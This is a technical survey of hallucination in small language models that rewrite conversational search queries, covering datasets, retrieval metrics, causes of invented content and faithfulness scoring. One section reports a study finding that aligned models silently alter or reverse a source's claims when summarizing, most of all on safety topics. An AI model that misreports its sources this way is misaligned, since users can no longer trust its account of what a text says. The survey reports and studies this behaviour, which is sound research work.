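# Hallucination in small language models that rewrite conversational queries: causes, measurement and reduction

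## What a conversational query rewriter does and what counts as an invented fact

A conversational query rewriter is a language model that turns the latest message in a conversation into a search query that makes sense on its own. People talking to an assistant leave out what earlier turns have made obvious. They write "it" or "they" for something they have already named, which linguists call coreference, or they drop words altogether, as in "What are some of the main types?", which is called ellipsis. A search engine that receives only such a message has little information to search with, so the rewriter adds what is missing from the earlier turns. Sometimes it also adds a date or a place that nobody in the conversation mentioned, which researchers call hallucination.

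### The task

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvSearch-R1*, write the task as a function. At turn t the user sends a query qₜ. The history Cₜ₋₁ holds all the earlier queries and the answers that the system gave. The rewriter f takes both and returns a standalone query rₜ:

rₜ = f(qₜ, Cₜ₋₁)

The standalone query then goes to a retriever, the search component that ranks passages from a collection. Zhu and colleagues define the ideal f as the one whose rewrites give the best average match between what the retriever returns and the passage known to be correct. This definition does not depend on where the words of rₜ came from. *Can You Unpack That?*, by Elgohary, Peskov and Boyd-Graber, instead defines a rewrite as valid if a correct answer to the rewrite alone is also a correct answer to the original question, read with its history.

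Search scores make it plain why the retriever needs the help. Zhu and colleagues compared raw follow-up questions with human rewrites on QReCC, a large set of conversations with web pages as the search collection. With BM25, a retriever that matches shared words, the raw questions scored 6.5 out of 100 and the human rewrites 39.8. With a dense retriever, which compares learned vectors, the figures were 10.2 and 38.4. (The score is MRR@3, which measures search quality only.)

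Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues found in *MTRAG* that sending the retriever the whole conversation, without rewriting, did consistently worse than sending only the last question, often because the retriever kept returning the same passages. A retriever can also be trained to read conversations, but this takes many conversations with marked passages and loses the advantage of using an existing search engine unchanged.

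### Why small models get the job

Rewriting comes before the search, so its delay adds to every reply. The delay depends mostly on model size. *HARISSA* (2026) reports timings for two versions of Qwen 3.5 on one NVIDIA A40 graphics card. The 2-billion-parameter version takes 44 milliseconds to read a prompt and about 8 to write each token (a word or word piece), while the 27-billion version takes 223 and about 50. At those speeds, a twenty-token rewrite would take about 0.2 seconds on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger. The test prompts were medical exam questions, and a long conversation would take longer to read.

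*MiniELM* (2025), a study of shopping search, reports that large generative rewriters are so slow and expensive that companies have to run them offline in advance, and their output becomes outdated. Microsoft's Azure AI Search uses a fine-tuned small model to produce up to ten variants of a query (Berntson, Stoica Beck and colleagues, *Introducing an improved generative query engine with query rewriting*), but this feature expands single queries and does not resolve conversations. In a related task, turning shopping requests into calls to a search interface, Daiber, Maricato and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned small models matched or beat large ones such as GPT-4o on search quality while running up to three times faster. Their study did not measure invented content.

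Privacy is the other reason. A model that runs on the phone works offline and doesn't send the conversation to a server. *MARRS* (Ates, Bhargava and colleagues, 2023) describes Apple's on-device rewriter, a recurrent network of only 4.5 million parameters that could copy words from its input. The small models that now do this work are much bigger, roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most are instruction-tuned, meaning that developers have trained them further to follow requests and hold a conversation. Phones can run the smallest of them quickly. In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B responded on a mobile device in under half a second, while the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 took up to 3.2 seconds. But small models don't always follow instructions. *Less Is More* (2026), a case study of small models inside an Android app, lists broken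 output formats and ignored constraints among the recurring failures. Ignored constraints matter for a rewriter because its most important instruction is a constraint, to add nothing.

### One conversation and seven rewrites

Suppose a user asks who wrote the play *Arcadia*, and the assistant answers Tom Stoppard. The user then asks, "When was it first performed?" A rewriter could produce any of the following.

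| Rewrite | Kind | Does the conversation support it? | Is its content true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed? | Faithful | Yes | Yes |
| When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed at the National Theatre in London? | Unsupported addition | No | Yes |
| When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed at the Royal Court Theatre in London? | Unsupported addition | No | No |
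| When was Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* first performed? | Wrong referent | No | Yes |
| When was the play *Arcadia* first performed? | Omission | Yes | Yes |
| When did Tom Stoppard write the play *Arcadia*? | Intent drift | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* was first performed in 1993. | Answering | No | Yes |

Even the faithful rewrite adds words, replacing "it" with "Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia*", which is normal. *Open-Domain Question Answering Goes Conversational via Question Rewriting* (Anantha, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced QReCC, compared the set of words in each question with the set in its human rewrite. In 52% of the rewrites, the annotator replaced some words with others, such as "it" with "Yoga". In 38% the annotator only added words, and in 1% only removed them. The remaining 9% were exact copies. Since 90% of the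 human rewrites contain new words, counting added words cannot by itself detect hallucination. Added content is an unsupported addition if it has no source in the history or the current query. A rewrite is faithful if it has no unsupported additions and does not contradict the history.

A wrong referent occurs when the rewriter replaces a pronoun or fills a gap with the wrong thing. The title *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* appears nowhere in the conversation, so here the wrong referent is also an unsupported addition. A wrong referent can also come from the conversation itself. In a question about whether the footballer Gabriel Batistuta had lived in other countries, a small neural rewriter trained by Elgohary and colleagues produced "besides touring in the Copa America", where the human reference had "besides Argentina". The tournament had been mentioned earlier, so a check that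 only looked for names absent from the conversation would have passed that rewrite.

Omission means leaving out something the search needs. A rewrite that says only "the play *Arcadia*" is still ambiguous, because there is a seventeenth-century play of nearly the same name, usually credited to James Shirley. Omission was the main fault of the Elgohary model, which shortened a question about what Chamberlain's men did during the Battle of Gettysburg to "What did Chamberlain's men do?" That rewrite is faithful, because it invents nothing, but it is a poor query.

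In the intent-drift example, the conversation supports everything in the rewritten query, since the first question was about who wrote the play, but the query asks about the play's composition when the user wanted a performance date. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WeFair*, distinguish hallucination, which the input does not support, from intent drift, which the input supports but the user did not mean.

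A rewriter that answers the question instead of rewriting it has failed at its task. It returns a statement, and a year given as the answer comes from the model's training data or is made up.

Sometimes the rewriter should return the user's question unchanged, a decision known as preservation. This would have been the right output if the user had typed out the full question about Stoppard's *Arcadia*. Apple's rewriter had a classifier that passed the user's words through when it predicted that they needed no change. The instruction for IBM's rewriting add-on to its Granite 3.2 8B model, printed in *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), covers the same case: if the question is already clear and standalone, "please DO NOT attempt to rewrite it".

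### Unsupported is not the same as false

The last two columns of the table rely on different evidence. A reader can tell whether a detail is unsupported from the conversation alone, but needs a theatre history to tell whether it is false. The rewrites that name the National Theatre and the Royal Court are both unsupported, but only the second is false, because *Arcadia* opened at the National Theatre in 1993.

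A rewrite can also be false but fully supported by the conversation. Suppose the assistant had wrongly credited the play to Harold Pinter. The faithful rewrite would then be "When was Harold Pinter's play *Arcadia* first performed?" A rewriter that changed Pinter to Stoppard would improve the query but contradict the history. That correction may be desirable, but a rewriter that sometimes overrules the conversation is doing a different job from one that restates it, and some of its corrections will be wrong.

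The obvious objection to counting a true detail as an error is that the detail helps retrieval. A page about the premiere probably mentions the National Theatre, so a query with those words has more to match. The query also passes Elgohary and colleagues' validity test, because the answer, 1993, stays the same.

But the answer stays the same only because the play happened to open there. *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead* was first performed at the Edinburgh Fringe in 1966, and the National Theatre company staged it in 1967. If a rewriter adds "by the National Theatre" to a question about that play's first performance, the addition is accurate, but the answer changes from 1966 to 1967. A true addition can narrow a question that the user left open. Someone who had only the conversation history and the rewrite couldn't tell that the National Theatre changes the answer and the Royal Court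 doesn't without looking up the plays.

Elgohary and colleagues seem to have seen the problem, since they gave annotators instructions that were stricter than their definition. They discouraged words that had not appeared in the previous utterances and asked annotators to copy phrases from the original question where possible.

### The datasets

Workers following those instructions produced CANARD, a set of 40,527 questions with human rewrites. The questions come from QuAC, an earlier collection in which one person asks about a Wikipedia section and another answers from it. Human rewrites are an imperfect standard of faithfulness. When a reviewer checked 50 of them, 95% had kept the meaning of the question and 90% were understandable without context. Elgohary and colleagues also mention rare cases in which a worker included part of the answer in the question, which means the reference rewrite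 itself contains an unsupported addition.

QReCC is larger, with about 80,000 questions in 13,600 conversations and a collection of 54 million passages. Its annotators typed their rewrites into a web search engine to find the answers. Retrieval studies usually drop the questions that have no marked passage, which leaves 8,124 test questions, according to *History-Aware Conversational Dense Retrieval* (2024).

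Most QReCC conversations stay on one subject. Adlakha and colleagues (2021) built *TopiOCQA* from 3,920 conversations that deliberately change subject, and 28% of turns need a different document from the turn before. These changes make it harder to choose the right referent, because the history contains many names that are no longer relevant. In *CompCQR* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost a little search quality on turns where the topic had shifted, while GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better on them than on the rest. The paper attributes the difference to model capacity, which is plausible, but a comparison of two models cannot establish this.

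TREC CAsT, the Conversational Assistance Track of the Text REtrieval Conference, is small and carefully judged. *CAsT 2019* (Dalton, Xiong and Callan, 2020) reports that in the track's first year assessors graded passages for 173 turns, and the organizers rewrote the queries by hand for comparison. The best system using the raw conversation reached an nDCG@3 of 0.436, against 0.589 for the best one using the hand-written queries, and the average gap between the two groups of systems more than doubled from the first turn to the eighth. In 2019 a question could refer back only to what the user had said. From 2020 it could also refer to the system's replies, according to *From Baseline to Top Performer* (2023). This change affects what counts as supported. In the *Arcadia* conversation the name Stoppard occurs only in the assistant's reply, so a rewriter given only the user's turns could not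 have used it faithfully.

MTRAG, from IBM, tests systems that search for documents and then write an answer from them. Its 110 conversations cover Wikipedia, finance, government pages and technical documentation, and yield 842 tasks, one for each turn. A follow-up, *MTRAG-UN* (2026), adds 666 more tasks. On MTRAG, rewriting modestly improved every retriever that Katsis and colleagues tried, raising nDCG@5 from 0.18 to 0.22 with BM25 and from 0.45 to 0.48 with the best retriever. One likely reason the gains were small is that only 120 of the 675 later turns in their search test depended on context, whereas nine in ten QReCC questions need some change. A rewriter that alters every MTRAG query therefore has more chances to harm a query than to improve one, which makes MTRAG a better test than QReCC of whether a rewriter preserves queries that are already complete.

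### nDCG and MRR

Nearly all these studies score rewriters by what the retriever finds. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average over all queries of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage in the ranked list. A query scores 1 if that passage is first, 0.5 if it is second and 0.25 if it is fourth. A number after the @ sign is a cut-off, so in MRR@3 a query whose first relevant passage is fourth scores 0. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

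Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) can account for several passages and how good each one is. CAsT's assessors graded passages from 0, for one that fails to meet the need, to 4, for one that meets it fully. The score adds up the value of the passages near the top of the list, giving less weight to lower positions. Under the usual formula, second place counts for about 63% as much as first, and third place for half. The sum is then divided by the sum for the best possible ordering, so a perfect ranking scores 1. CAsT uses nDCG@3 as its main measure. According to *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), the 2026 shared task built on MTRAG uses nDCG@5 and counts only questions that the documents can answer.

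Neither formula contains the text of the rewrite. If the faithful *Arcadia* query puts the right passage second and the query that names the National Theatre puts it first, the unsupported addition doubles the reciprocal rank for that question, from 0.5 to 1. Closeness to a human rewrite also differs from retrieval performance. In *SCAI-QReCC Shared Task on Conversational Question Answering* (2022), a competition on QReCC, the system whose rewrites shared the most words with the human rewrites did not get the highest MRR.

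## How invented content gets into a rewrite

A rewriter produces its query one token at a time. At each step the model takes in the instruction, the history, the current query and the words it has already written, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole rewrite is the product of these steps:

P(r | I, C, q) = P(r₁ | I, C, q) × P(r₂ | I, C, q, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | I, C, q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

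Here I is the instruction, C the history, q the current query, and r₁ to rₙ the tokens of the rewrite. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The formula has no term for where a word came from. Names in the conversation and associations from training both raise the probabilities of certain tokens, and their effects are combined in the same set of scores.

Suppose the user asks "When was it first performed?" after the exchange about Stoppard's *Arcadia*. The model can copy "When was" and "first performed" from the query, and replace "it" with the title and the playwright's name from the history. The rewrite is then complete, and the faithful next token is a question mark. But in ordinary prose "first performed" often continues with "at" or "in", so those tokens have some probability too. If the software picks "at", the rewrite has already gone wrong, because the next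 words almost have to name a place and the conversation doesn't contain one. The model can then only supply a place from its training.

A model can add unsupported content to a rewrite for several reasons. It may favor a memorized association over the conversation history, misread what "it" refers to, or follow its habits as a chat assistant instead of the instruction to rewrite. Sometimes the conversation leaves the reference unclear, but the model still has to output something. Flawed training examples, rewards for queries that resemble answers, a high sampling temperature and hints about the subject in the prompt can make these problems worse. Most of the experiments on these causes used question answering, summarizing or paraphrasing, and measured neither search quality nor invented content in rewrites, so applying their findings to rewriters is an inference.

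### Memory against the conversation

Suppose again that the assistant has wrongly credited *Arcadia* to Harold Pinter. A model that learned the right author in training could put either name in the rewrite. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested which answer models give in such cases. They gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. The models ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen3 at 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. On average they gave the memorized capital 30% of the time. With books and their authors the figure was only 18%, partly because some models had no memorized answer to give. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name a single author even without a false statement.

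Fouilhé and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into token probabilities. The probabilities of the two capitals separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. Changing the form of the question moved the rate of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points in a single model, and a fluent passage elaborating the false claim increased reliance on the context in all 31 models. A rewriter might therefore keep Pinter's name after a long discussion of "Pinter's *Arcadia*" but replace it after a passing mention.

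Memory probably interferes less with rewriting than with these tests, where the model's only task is to recall a fact. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between context and memory substantially harm performance on tasks that need a lot of stored knowledge, but have little effect on tasks that need hardly any. A model needs hardly any stored knowledge to replace a pronoun with a name from two lines earlier.

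Conflict tests also leave out the most typical unsupported addition. When a rewriter adds "at the National Theatre", the conversation names no other venue that could conflict with the model's memory. A model could therefore follow the context in every one of Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts and still make this kind of addition.

### Instruction tuning and reliance on context

Most small rewriters start out as chat models. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that chat training first increases a model's reliance on supplied text over memory and then reduces it, even though many training examples ask the model to work from a text that the user supplies. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them during training with passages that contradicted well-known facts. Llama 2 7B's reliance on the passage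 rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall appeared when the model had to end a famous saying with a word that the user had specified. This test is closer to rewriting because the user's instruction, rather than a passage, conflicts with memory.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. The decline persisted when they removed training examples that mentioned the countries and capitals in one of their tests, and when they kept only examples that came with a context. They propose that the context in some examples supplies something the model doesn't know, while in others it repeats what the model already knows, as when a question about who wrote *Arcadia* comes with a passage naming Stoppard. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors where it lacks the information,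 and correcting them teaches it to use the context. Once those errors are small, the redundant examples have more influence on training, and the model can improve on them by recalling the answer instead. Goyal and colleagues derived this dynamic mathematically for a one-layer model. For the full-size models, it remains a well-supported hypothesis.

The chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, may be another cause. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that instruction-tuned models are worse at using information from the user's text when the prompt includes the template. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that instructions that depend on a supplied context were rare in all three training sets examined, which could teach a model to give the user's words less weight.

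Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each accompanied by eight documents. The models learned to depend more on context when more of those documents were about the exam's subject. Across model sizes, they then did better when documents supported the right answer and worse when documents were misleading or absent. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, also found that models trained with context attend to it more and draw less on stored knowledge.

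These results are consistent with each other if fine-tuning helps only when the training examples force the model to read the conversation. Rewriting examples do this, because a model can't use its knowledge of the theatre to work out what "it" refers to in a particular conversation. Fine-tuning on them should therefore make the model rely more on the history, a benefit that a general chat model given a rewriting prompt doesn't get. Such fine-tuning may also make the model worse at following instructions. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on context-dependent tasks and found that the model's answers became more faithful but its instruction-following scores fell by 37.9%. That loss would hardly matter in a model used only for rewriting, unless the model stopped following the instruction to add nothing.

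The effect of chat training also differs between model families. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that memorized answers became 12.7 points less common in Qwen3 but 20.9 points more common in the Instruct version of Ministral 3, where the increase for book authors was 38 points. A developer can't assume that two small chat models of similar size will handle the conversation history the same way.

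### Losing track of what "it" means

A misread reference becomes an unsupported addition when the model fails to recover the right name from the history and supplies a plausible one instead. Suppose that after the exchange about *Arcadia* the user spends several turns on a production of *Hamlet*, and then asks, "And the Stoppard play, when was it first performed?" The right title is now far back in the history. A rewriter might pick *Hamlet*, the most recent play, which would be a wrong referent but not an invented one. Or it might write *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, which appears nowhere in the conversation but is likely in this context because it is a Stoppard play about two characters from *Hamlet*.

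*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of the first half of this error. In 35 of its 209 tasks, all in Chinese, a model has to connect an indirect reference to something mentioned at least 20 turns earlier, despite a more recent mention of a similar item. In one, the user explains how to handle tickets about refund evidence, later brings up a ticket about resubmitted documents, and then asks whether "it" still goes the same way. The typical mistake is to take "it" to mean the recent ticket. Across all six kinds of task, GPT-5.5, the best of 22 frontier configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their difficulty, so this figure is a poor guide to performance in ordinary conversations, and they tested no small models.

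Long histories are hard mainly because they can contain competing values, such as *Hamlet* and *Arcadia*. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned coding, maths, database and other tasks into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request. The mean task score was 0.778 when the final request arrived in a single message. It fell only to 0.734 when they lengthened the conversation with turns that changed nothing, but to 0.469 in conversations of the same length that contained revisions.

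In a part of their work that comes close to rewriting, they used a separate model to read the conversation and state what the user currently wants, then passed that statement to the model doing the task. A separate model with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the task score was only 0.266, but additional training raised it to 0.445. These scores measure success at the final task, not invented content, but they suggest that the smallest models have trouble keeping track of a conversation without training for it.

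There is less direct evidence from rewriters, and it is older. In *CO3* (2024), which trained rewriters with few labelled examples, a comparison model sometimes rewrote an earlier sentence of the conversation instead of the current query, and difficult references became more common as conversations went on. *Few-Shot Generative Conversational Query Rewriting* (2020) found through manual analysis that a fine-tuned GPT-2 left out context more often than it added false information. Neither analysis included counts. GPT-2 also had no chat training, so it lacked the resulting habits.

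### Answering, elaborating and correcting

Chat training mostly teaches a model to answer questions, but a rewriter receives a question that it must not answer. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this conflict in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*. They told models to paraphrase a story summary followed by a question about it, such as who a character had murdered. The correct output was a paraphrase of both. Llama 3.1 8B produced a correct output in 0 of 100 cases, Qwen 2.5 7B in 3%, and Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o in 0%. GPT-4o judged the outputs, but Hwang and colleagues checked by hand that most failures were attempts to answer the question. Most outputs were also far shorter than the inputs.

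When Hwang and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question in the input as text and not to solve it, its success rate at translating passages containing questions rose only to 13%. The model also did worse on longer inputs, translating 28% of passages correctly when they averaged 362 tokens and 5% when they averaged about 3,000.

Query rewriters fail far less often than this, or they would not be used. In the test, the model had to reproduce several hundred words before it reached the question, whereas a rewriter only has to output a question, and its prompt says so. But the same tendency can appear in a milder form. "When was Tom Stoppard's 1993 play *Arcadia* first performed?" is still a question, so it would pass a format check, but the model has added the answer, 1993. If the year were wrong, the search would favour pages that mention the wrong year.

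Some systems encourage this on purpose. *CHIQ* (2024) uses one prompt to guess terms that the coming answer might contain and another to spell out references and acronyms in the history, before a rewriter produces the query. In its manual case analysis, these prompts generally helped retrieval but sometimes introduced wrong facts, which hurt the ranking. This evidence comes from actual query rewriting, but again there is no count of how often the errors occurred.

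Correcting the user is a third habit. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, studied how often models change what a source claims without telling the reader. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Each pair shared the same template, but one version made a claim that models accept and the other a claim that they reject. The models had to summarize what the document claimed, and another model judged the summaries. The measure, FaithGap, is the difference between two rates:

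FaithGap = faithful summaries of agreeable documents (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable documents (%)

A model that only reports its source would have a gap of zero. Every aligned model (one trained further to be helpful and safe) had a positive gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The study covered 22 model versions, including open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

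The gap grew during training. For Tulu 3 8B, it was 6.3 points after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example responses, and 26.1 points after direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The type of error also changed in Tulu 3 70B. On safety-related topics, the share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without any warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the cause is DPO itself or the preferences used to train the model.

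For a rewriter, the equivalent is changing Pinter to Stoppard. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish their finding from hallucination because the models altered something in the source instead of adding something new. A rewrite can do both at once, since the new name contradicts the history and, if Stoppard has not come up, is also an unsupported addition.

The size of the effect depends on the subject, and the gaps were largest for health misinformation, social bias and similar subjects. When the open models answered a question about the document instead of summarizing it, the average gap was 30.6 points for safety-related claims but 9.5 for ordinary facts and mathematics. When Zahraei and colleagues removed safety data from the training, faithfulness improved on safety topics and got slightly worse on factual ones, so they attribute the factual errors mainly to the model's own knowledge. A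 theatre credit is an ordinary fact, so a follow-up about a dubious cure would be more exposed to silent correction. The user asking about the cure may also need to find pages about the claim as stated. Instructing the models to be faithful raised the overall faithfulness rate by a median of 8.8 points, but it made 5 of 15 models worse.

### When the conversation leaves the reference open

Sometimes the conversation doesn't contain enough information to identify what the user is referring to. For example, a user might write, "I saw a play set in an English country house last night. When was it first performed?" *Arcadia* fits the description, but so do many other plays, so a rewriter that inserts that title is guessing. The faithful rewrite, "When was the play set in an English country house first performed?", is nearly useless as a search query. A person would ask which play the user saw,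 but a rewriter can usually only return a query.

Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, measured how models behave when a pronoun has two possible referents. After a few sentences about a helicopter, an owl and a drum, the user asks, "Why can it fly?" They accepted a response if it asked for clarification, hedged or covered both flying things. Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 13% of cases and otherwise nearly always committed to an answer that left one of them out. When only one item in the conversation could fly, every model gave an acceptable response more than 90% of the time, so a lack of common sense was not the problem. Ellinger and Groh then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on 1,388 pairs of good and bad responses, and its success rate rose to 96%. Most of its responses now asked for clarification or hedged, so a rewriter could benefit from this training only if it had some way to pass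 such responses on to the user.

In the best-known study of premature guessing, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions for tasks such as coding, database queries and arithmetic into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the full instruction at once. The models' best attempts got only moderately worse, but the difference between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi trace this partly to early answers in which the model assumes details the user has not yet given. The model then relies on those answers even after the user supplies the real details. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes the same tendency and cites newer benchmarks in which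 models also ask for clarification too seldom.

None of Laban and Hayashi's tasks was query rewriting, but one of their controls suggests that rewriting can be part of the solution. When they put all the pieces of a task into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that search before they answer. Spreading a question over several turns made the answers less accurate, but consolidating the conversation recovered all the lost accuracy with some kinds of retriever.

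A premature assumption can still reach the rewriter through the history. Suppose the assistant replies to the remark about the country house with "That sounds like *Arcadia*", and the user asks when it was first performed without confirming the guess. The title is now in the conversation, so a rewrite that contains it is faithful by definition, and a check that compares the rewrite with the history will not catch the guess.

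### What should change with model size

Several of these studies tested small and large models on the same task.

| Study | What the figure measures | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Facts recalled with no conflicting statement | Qwen3 Base 0.6B: 28% | Qwen3 Base 14B: 64% |
| Zahraei and colleagues | FaithGap (lower is better) | Llama 3.1 8B: 7.2 points | Llama 3.1 70B: 26.1 points |
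| Hwang and colleagues | Maths problems paraphrased, not solved | Llama 3.1 8B: 43% | Llama 3.1 70B: 81% |
| Ellinger and Groh | Acceptable responses to an ambiguous "it" | Llama 3.1 8B: 13% | Qwen3 32B: 62% |
| Laban and Hayashi | Performance kept when details arrive over several turns | Llama 3.1 8B: 62.5% | Llama 3.3 70B: 64.2% |

Larger models should replace what the conversation says with memorized facts more often, because they have memorized more. Fouilhé and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of memorized answers, and of 0.81 for questions about book authors. A small rewriter is therefore less likely to change Pinter to Stoppard. But it can still write "first performed at", which must be followed by the name of a theatre, without having memorized the right one. If small models do add such details, a larger share of them should be false, such as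 the Royal Court where a larger model would have correctly named the National Theatre. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

Larger models should misread references less often, at least up to a point, since the 9-billion-parameter model in Zhang and colleagues' study already matched one more than ten times as large. It is harder to predict how size affects whether a model answers the text instead of rewriting it. The larger Llama was much better at leaving a maths problem unsolved, but both sizes failed completely on the long passages that ended in a question.

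With open references, training seems to matter more than size. Ellinger and Groh's 8-billion-parameter model did far better after DPO than the 32-billion-parameter model did without it. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, large models lost about as much performance as small ones when the user revealed a task bit by bit.

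## How faithfulness to the conversation is scored

A test of faithfulness has to compare the rewrite with the conversation. The oldest measures, which also take the least computation, instead count the words the rewrite shares with a reference rewrite, usually one that a person wrote in advance. More careful methods look for added words that have no source in the conversation, use another model to check whether the conversation supports the rewrite, or edit the conversation to see whether the rewrite changes with it.

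### Overlap with a reference rewrite

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Incomplete Utterance Rewriting on Editing Operation*, use four standard overlap scores to evaluate rewriters of chat messages. The strictest, exact match, is the share of rewrites that are identical to the reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of the rewrite also occurs in the reference. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and lowers the score of a rewrite that is shorter than the reference:

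pₙ = n-grams of the rewrite that occur in the reference ÷ all n-grams of the rewrite

BLEU-N = min(1, e^(1 − R/L)) × (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

L is the length of the rewrite in words, and R is the length of the reference. ROUGE-n divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference the rewriter recovered.

The restoration F-score leaves out whatever the rewriter merely copied from the query. It considers only restored n-grams, which contain at least one word that the user's query lacked:

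precision = restored n-grams found in both texts ÷ restored n-grams in the rewrite

recall = restored n-grams found in both texts ÷ restored n-grams in the reference

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the *Arcadia* conversation, the query is "When was it first performed?" and the reference rewrite is "When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed?" Four other rewrites would score as follows.

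| Rewrite | Faithful? | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-1 | Restoration F (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was Tom Stoppard's play *Travesties* first performed? | No | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| When did *Arcadia* premiere? | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| When was Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* first performed at the National Theatre in London? | No | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| When was the play *Arcadia* first performed? | Yes | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

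*Travesties*, another Stoppard play, does not appear in the conversation. The rewrite that includes it still shares seven of its eight words with the reference and gets the best BLEU and restoration scores in the table. "When did *Arcadia* premiere?" has the right meaning but shares only two of its four words with the reference, so it gets the lowest score on every metric except exact match, which is zero for all four rewrites.

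ROUGE-1 gives the National Theatre rewrite a perfect score because it only checks whether the reference's words are present. The restoration F-score penalizes both additions and omissions, and here it gives the same score to the rewrite that invents a venue and the one that leaves out the playwright. Restoration precision alone would score them 0.40 and 0.67, but the *Travesties* rewrite would still score higher than both, at 0.75.

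BLEU scores also differ little between good and bad rewriters, because most words in any rewrite come from the query. *Incomplete Utterance Rewriting with Editing Operation Guidance and Utterance Augmentation* (2025), by the same group, compares a new system with BART, an older text generator, on a set of Chinese dialogues. The new system scored 10 points higher on the restoration F-score but only 3 points higher on BLEU-1. Messages that need no change raise the averages further. On a set of English task dialogues, the new system matched the reference exactly for 97.9% of messages that needed no edits, 62.6% of those that needed one, and none of those that needed five.

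On another Chinese dataset, GPT-4 with five examples in its prompt matched the reference exactly in 35.7% of cases, compared with 79.9% for the new system. The paper attributes GPT-4's low score to incomplete rewriting and hallucination. Both may well have occurred, but exact match also marks a correct rewrite as wrong if it uses different words, and the paper doesn't report how often either problem occurred.

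Sometimes the reference rewrite is wrong. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a human annotator took "their" to mean camelid mammals in general when the user meant alpacas. A model that correctly wrote "alpacas" would lose points for not matching that reference.

### Added words with no source in the conversation

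Cao and colleagues also counted the rewrites that contained at least one word absent from the reference. On the English task dialogues, the share was 12.75% for a version of their system without its main improvement and 8.25% for the full system. This count comes closer to measuring invented content, but "premiere" would count as an error because the reference uses "first performed". Checking the added words against the conversation instead avoids depending on one person's wording.

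The simplest version counts names. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) defines a ratio of this kind for simulated users, and it carries over directly to rewriters:

hallucination ratio = H ÷ (H + G)

G is the number of names that have a source in the dialogue history or the user's profile, and H is the number that have none. For a rewriter, the current query would also count as a source. Of the four names in the National Theatre rewrite, Tom Stoppard and *Arcadia* have a source, but National Theatre and London do not, so its ratio is 0.5.

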